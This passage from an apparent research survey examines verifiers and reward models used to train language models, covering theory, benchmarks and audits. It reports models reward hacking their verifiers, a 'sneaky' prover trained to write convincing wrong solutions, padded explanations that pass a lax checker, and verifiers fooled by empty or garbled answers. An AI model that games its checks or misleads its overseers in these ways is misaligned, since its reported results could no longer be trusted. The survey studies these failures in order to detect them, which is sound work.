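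A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than both in every branch of mathematics, but its own verifier assigned the scores, and only its generator had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

### What theory guarantees

When a verifier guides a generator, its mistakes can change which steps it receives next. If it rejects a correct step in a solution, the generator may try a more unusual one. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies what a verifier can guarantee under these conditions. The verifier reads a solution step by step, and after each mistake an expert tells it whether the step was correct.

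The basic argument is short. Suppose the perfect verifier is one of a finite set H of possible verifiers. The learner accepts a step if most of the verifiers still in the running would accept it. Whenever this gives a wrong verdict, at least half of them were wrong, and the learner discards those. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so

number of mistakes ≤ log₂|H|

With a million possible verifiers, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Unlike an accuracy figure, this bound holds no matter who or what writes the solutions. A new generator can still cause mistakes, but the total across all generators never exceeds 19.

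The majority rule treats both kinds of mistakes alike. But a false acceptance often does more harm, because later steps build on the wrong step, whereas after a false rejection the generator can try again. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining verifier would reject. With a million possible verifiers, it can make as many as 999,999 mistakes, all false rejections. Allowing a single false acceptance cuts the worst case to at most 1,413 mistakes in total.

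Balcan and colleagues then combine the verifier with a generator. They assume that, on most problems, the generator has at least a probability α of proposing a correct next step whenever all the steps so far are correct. With α = 0.5 and 20 steps, a generator working alone might finish a correct solution only once in a million attempts. In the combined system, the generator keeps proposing a next step until the verifier accepts one, and the system returns "I don't know" if too many proposals fail. After enough training, the chance that it returns a wrong solution is at most the verifier's soundness error, which shrinks as training continues. This holds even if the generator's proposals depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts.

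This requires training the verifier on solutions that its own verdicts have helped to produce. Balcan and colleagues prove that training it on a perfect verifier's records is not enough. They construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, and then often proposes a particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its records never contain that wrong one. A verifier trained on those records will sometimes reject a correct step and then face a candidate unlike any it has seen.

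The penalty depends on the number of training examples, m, and on d, a measure of how complex the set of possible verifiers is. A learner trained on the records has a soundness error of order d/m, unless it rejects a large share of good solutions. A learner trained on its own interactions has an error of about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and m = 100,000, these errors are roughly 1% and 0.001%.

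The assumptions are demanding. The set of possible verifiers must include a perfect one, and training requires true labels, either from an expert or from a complete list of the few correct solutions to each problem. The guarantee for the combined system also applies only to the generator and the kind of problems used in training. Shao and colleagues' loop follows the theory by training on fresh outputs, but in its last rounds the system itself produced the verifier's labels, a case the theory doesn't cover.

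### Generators trained to be checkable

The remedies discussed so far change the verifier, but developers can also train the generator to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They did so because ordinary training, which rewarded a model only for correct answers, made its solutions accurate but hard for people to judge under a time limit.

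Their method trains two models from the GPT-4 family, a large one that writes solutions, called the prover, and a smaller verifier. The prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. As the "helpful" prover it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing. As the "sneaky" prover it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Training goes in rounds:

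1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples that the provers wrote in earlier rounds and a known answer to each problem.
2. The prover trains in both roles against the new verifier.

The sneaky prover keeps finding weaknesses in the verifier, and the next round of verifier training tries to correct them. This resembles hardening, except that the search for weaknesses is continuous and the prover is as capable as the generator whose work the verifier is meant to check.

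Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more accurately. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew subtler. Nobody had trained the people, and one model wrote both sets of solutions, so the instruction to help or mislead was enough to change people's accuracy.

The method therefore makes checking easier only if the user knows that the generator is trying to help. The small verifier has some protection in either case, because it trained against the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game yields a verifier that no prover can fool. In the proof, the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, whereas in their experiments the verifier faced only models from the same family, with limited training. A more capable model might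 still produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Making solutions easier to check also limited the gain in accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover was more accurate than the model they started from, but less accurate than the one they trained only for correct answers. Later rounds narrowed this gap but did not close it.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the drawback as modest, but consider it plausible that solutions get harder for people to check as problems get harder. They argue that researchers would then need to know whether the helpful prover had started to rely on arguments that only seem sound. A verdict of right or wrong can't show this, because a judge may reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. They therefore assembled five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed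 language Lojban, in which experts either confirmed that a solution was right or identified its errors.

DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses a similar concern by penalising the verifier for inventing faults. Its generator is cooperative in another way, since it reports the flaws it finds. But the reward for honesty depends on the verifier's score, so the generator has no incentive to report a flaw the verifier can't detect.

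### Answers that come with a certificate

A generator can cooperate most fully by supplying a proof that an exact program can check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by experts in specialised fields. The model's proofs were not in a form that a program could check, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. As with the verifiers described above, the reader's job is harder when the generator is more persuasive.

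Later in the year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on open problems, including two posed by Paul Erdős, with proofs formalised in Lean. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and finally it translated each argument into Lean. As with any sound checker, Lean's accuracy on the formal proofs does not depend on what generated them.

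The formal statement may still not match the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them established nothing, and others were impossible to prove. Experts can carefully read the statements of ten famous problems. But when a model also writes the statements, and there are too many to read, the error rate again depends on the generator. A system in the survey that automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong.

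That may still be good enough for training. The same system used Lean to confirm or reject a model's majority answer, and models trained this way did about as well as models trained with true answers. In one case, their averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56.

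## Does accuracy on a fixed benchmark predict accuracy in use?

People often choose a verifier by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of candidates whose correct verdicts are already known. The scores are comparable because every verifier judges the same candidates, and testing takes little work because nobody has to train a model or label new outputs. But the candidates usually come from generators other than the one the verifier will be used with. Researchers call accuracy on such candidates off-policy accuracy. On-policy accuracy is accuracy on outputs from the model whose outputs the verifier filters or that it helps to train.

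A new generator can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose verifier A catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of misread questions, while verifier B catches 70% of each. On a benchmark where 80% of the wrong answers contain arithmetic slips and the other 20% misread the question, A has a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.78 and B has 0.70. If a new generator's wrong answers are 20% slips and 80% misreadings, A's TNR falls to 0.42 and B's stays at 0.70.

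### How well benchmark scores predict results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for fixed benchmarks. The test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, with answers mostly from 20 models. On most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Scores on the test correlated strongly with the results of best-of-N selection but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Reinforcement learning results could drop sharply if the reward model and the generator came from different model lineages, so Malik and colleagues warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model.

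Other benchmarks are less predictive of performance in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models on three benchmarks of personal preferences and compared those rankings with the models' rankings in use. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean there was no relationship. The most predictive benchmark had a correlation of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and the other two had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

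Large differences in accuracy seem to matter more than small ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that explain their verdicts, and found that their accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the models they trained. All the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. A stricter score, which also checked the reward models' reasons, correlated at 0.95 with the trained models' performance.

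*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a reward model the way people will use it, for example by measuring the quality of its best-of-N choices. A benchmark of ranked answers resembles best-of-N selection much more than it resembles training.

### Why a perfectly accurate scorer can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. It defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the two scores are. Best-of-N selection also depends only on the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on the gaps between scores.

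In a simple model of training, each answer y has its own adjustable number θ, and the generator's probability of writing y, π(y), is proportional to e^θ. Following the gradient of the average reward then changes θ at the rate

π(y) × (reward of y − mean reward)

Suppose a generator is equally likely to give a right answer or a wrong one, and two scorers both rank the right answer higher. If the first scorer gives rewards of 1 and 0, the rate for the right answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the second gives 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is fifty times slower.

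The relevant quantity is the reward variance:

reward variance = the mean of (reward of y − mean reward)² over the generator's answers

The variance of the reward is 0.25 for the first scorer and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

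Multiplying every reward by 50 would fix the slow scorer in this example, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a scorer can have low variance because it uses most of the scale to separate answers that the generator rarely writes. The same scorer may have high variance for a generator that writes those answers often.

To test the theory, the researchers used the small language model Pythia-2.8B as the generator and trained five reward models on different mixtures of its answer pairs and pairs from a standard dataset of other models' answers. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between scores. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward.

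| Training prompts with the generator's own answers | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then trained Pythia against each of the six scorers. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Pythia improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate scorer than with less accurate ones.

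These negative correlations make accuracy look less useful than it was, because the sixth reward model was built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, ranking by on-policy accuracy gave the same order as ranking by reward variance or by the rise in the reward used for training. Ranking by off-policy accuracy gave nearly the opposite order. The reward model with the best off-policy accuracy of the five was the least accurate on the answers it would score. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while the true one falls.

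The theory also implies that no reward model is best for every generator. A question might have two excellent answers, with one reward model giving a high reward only to the first and another only to the second. A generator that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a generator that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first.

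A further experiment trained several Pythia and Llama models with each of four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench. The best reward model, measured by the true reward it produced, depended on the generator. The one with the lowest benchmark score gave rewards with the highest variance for every generator. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward to match. High variance therefore does not make up for low accuracy. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training runs were short, which favours reward models that raise reward quickly over accurate ones.

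### A more accurate verifier that training exploited

A verifier can score better on a fixed benchmark and still be easier to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found an example among verifiers that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key. They collected 8,000 answers from four language models and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the key. GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000.

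Widely used rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones, often because the format was unfamiliar. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models could solve and whose answers the rules handled badly.

To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recheck whatever the program rejected. They tried the model both as released and after fine-tuning it for verification. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B using the program with each version of the model, and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point in training.

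| Verifier | Precision on rechecked answers | TPR on rechecked answers | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | – | – | 55.0% |
| Program, then the released model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| Program, then the fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned verifier was better on both measures, but the generator trained with it was worse at math. During that run, the generator learned to exploit the verifier, and the training reward diverged upward from GPT-4o's verdicts at about step 450. The table shows each run's best point, so it leaves out any later harm.

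The researchers then gave various verifiers deliberately bad answers, such as empty characters and garbled text. These easily fooled the verifiers that write out their reasoning, with or without fine-tuning. Verifiers that return a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation. The original test set couldn't have revealed the weakness, because it contained only ordinary attempts to answer the questions.

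### Auditing a verifier before training

A fixed test can include bad answers that a generator might learn to produce. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried this in a setting where the true quality of every output can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A good explanation cites those features and few others.

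The researchers compared this exact verifier with several flawed ones. One checks only whether the explanation names the right decision. Another, the sufficiency verifier, checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. A "recall" verifier checks for missing features but ignores irrelevant ones. Some verifiers treat similar features as interchangeable, and others misread each feature with some probability.

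Before training anything, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations for 60 situations, ranging from faithful ones to ones padded with irrelevant features. They paired explanations of different quality and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse one, which they call the selection error. A tie counted as half. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

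They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. The exact score, measured on rules the model hadn't seen, was 0.73 before this training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error before training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats similar features as interchangeable | 0.030 | 0.84, 0.81 |
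| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.132 | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.71 |

Selection error predicted the order well, except for the last row. The verifier that checks only the decision gave nearly every explanation the maximum score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps and changed little. Under the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to cite about eight features when three would have been enough. In one run, the verifier scored the result at 0.94, while the exact score was 0.67.

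The researchers summarised the damage, meaning the loss of exact score compared with training on the exact verifier, in a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with any learning signal

For this formula, they repeated the audit on the rules used in training. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal on 60% of steps, the formula predicts damage of 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Optimistic verifiers do more harm because they reward a bad habit that the model can learn, whereas pessimistic ones mostly waste good examples.

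The formula fitted the 13 training runs closely, but the researchers had chosen it after seeing those runs. When they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, both of the formula's constants fell to less than a third of their original values. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repetitions, though never more than 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Optimistic verifiers still did more harm for a given selection error. The audit can therefore suggest which verifiers are dangerous, but not how much they will reduce accuracy.

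The audit did pass one informative test. A language model acting as judge gave higher scores than the exact verifier at the start of training, so the researchers expected trouble. But the audit found a selection error of only 0.09 and a slightly pessimistic average, and the trained model ended at 0.87, level with training on the exact verifier.

The audit worked partly because the researchers had thought of padding and included padded explanations among their examples. Without them, it would have missed the sufficiency verifier's main flaw. In most fields, nobody can list every way to cheat, and no program can compute the true score.

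### Benchmarks built from stronger models' answers

Another response is to bring the benchmark closer to current use. Many older tests of step-by-step verifiers contain solutions by weak models, or correct solutions into which researchers inserted errors. Pandit and colleagues designed *Hard2Verify*, described earlier, to test verifiers on natural mistakes by strong models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions without tools, and experts marked them with the official solutions for reference. About 79% of the solutions answer open-ended problems, such as proofs, compared with 10% in the older benchmark ProcessBench, so a verifier can't do well just by recalling a final answer.

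ProcessBench and the newer Hard2Verify both ask a verifier to find the first error in a solution, or to report that there is none. Scores were much lower on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and some models that scored above 60 on ProcessBench scored below 20 on Hard2Verify.

Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. Their two summary measures reveal how extreme this was. One is balanced accuracy, and the other, called balanced F1, is

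2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

When judging individual steps, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7%. These are the arithmetic and harmonic means of two rates, the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected, so one rate is about 98% and the other about 14%. Since weak verifiers accept too much, the 98% must be the share of correct steps accepted, so GPT-4.1 missed about 86% of the wrong steps.

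Stronger generators may not be the only cause of the drop, because the problems are also harder and the marking is stricter. The benchmark also measures only how well a verifier catches the mistakes of three models from 2025, and newer models may make different ones.

### Checking verdicts on a model's own outputs

An on-policy audit checks a sample of the verifier's verdicts on the outputs of the model in use, so it doesn't rely on mistakes made by other models. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit for a model that learns to disprove false mathematical statements. Each statement is a true theorem with a condition removed. The model proposes a counterexample, and a short program checks whether it meets the remaining conditions and contradicts the conclusion. Another language model wrote these programs,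 so they could contain mistakes.

The researchers sampled 177 of the trained models' own proposals from several training runs, and one researcher judged whether each was a valid counterexample. That researcher agreed with 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. None of the four disagreements came from a faulty program, and the researchers found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the programs.

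The audit gives a precision of 98%, but not the TPR or FPR directly, because the researchers sampled accepted and rejected proposals separately. To recover those rates, we also need A, the share of all proposals that the program accepts:

TPR = A × (99/101) / (A × (99/101) + (1 − A) × (2/76))

If the program accepts half of all proposals, the TPR is 97% and the FPR is 2%. If it accepted only 5%, the same audit results would imply a TPR of 66% and an FPR of 0.1%, because the small error rate among rejections would apply to many more proposals.

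One person's judgment is a weak standard, especially when that person helped to build the system. The audit also pooled outputs from different runs, so it can't show whether the error rates changed during training.

Robotics has similar gaps. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 robotics verifiers, which judge things like whether a robot has opened a drawer. Of the 13 benchmarks and evaluation systems they examined, 11 had measured the verifier's error on the kind of data it would judge. The other two use verifiers to score simulated videos of robots but hadn't measured the verifiers' errors on such videos. This can matter, because one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between simulated and real recordings of the same tasks. Every agreement rate in the survey came from behaviour that nobody had optimised against the verifier. Wan and colleagues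 found no robotics study that measured how a verifier's accuracy diverges from the benefit of training on it.

### How to measure a verifier in use

Few studies have directly examined how a verifier's error rates change during training. Gupta and Joshi say that growing error during training is still a hypothesis for checkers with an answer key or a set of tests. Their main evidence is the fall in true negative rate that Zhou and colleagues measured outside training, with verifiers that had no answer key. Egashira and colleagues tracked error rates throughout training, but they had introduced the errors themselves.

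Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to report false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the generator's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Wan and colleagues ask for much the same in robotics. Combined with the evidence above, their recommendations suggest this procedure:

1. Sample outputs from the actual generator on the problems it will face. For best-of-N selection, include the winning candidates, since those are the ones that people will use.
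2. Record the share that the verifier accepts, then draw random samples of accepted and rejected outputs.
3. Have people or a more reliable checker label both samples without seeing the verdicts. Calculate the TPR and FPR, with intervals.
4. Repeat this at the start, at regular points during training and at the end, with the same labelling rules. In Huang's experiment, a single check at step 300 would have come too early to catch the exploitation.
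5. Search for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, including empty and padded ones.
6. Score the first and last versions of the generator with other verifiers that played no part in training.

For the last step, Wan and colleagues propose dividing the gain in the outside verifiers' score by the gain in the training verifier's score. If the training verifier's score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the outside score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, only a quarter of the gain carried over. The outside verifiers may share the training verifier's blind spots, so a high ratio is weaker evidence than a gain measured with correct labels.

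How many labels are enough depends on the question. In the counterexample audit, 2 of 101 acceptances were wrong, or 2.0%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions near zero, gives a 95% interval of

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With q = 2/101, n = 101 and z = 1.96, the interval is (0.0388 ± 0.0332)/1.038, or 0.5% to 6.9%. The true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be three times the measured one. Even finding no mistakes in 100 acceptances would be compatible with a rate of about 3%.

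Detecting a change takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the false positive rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, an auditor needs about 200 wrong outputs from each of the two points in training. If the generator is right 90% of the time, that means a simple random sample of about 2,000 outputs at each point. Sampling rejected outputs more heavily finds wrong ones faster, but the auditor must then weight the results by the acceptance rate, as in the example about counterexamples.

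Several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to one question had a correlation of 0.53. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here the divisor is 4.7, so 800 answers to 100 questions provide about as much information as 170 independent answers. An auditor who can label only 200 answers should therefore label one answer to each of 200 questions.
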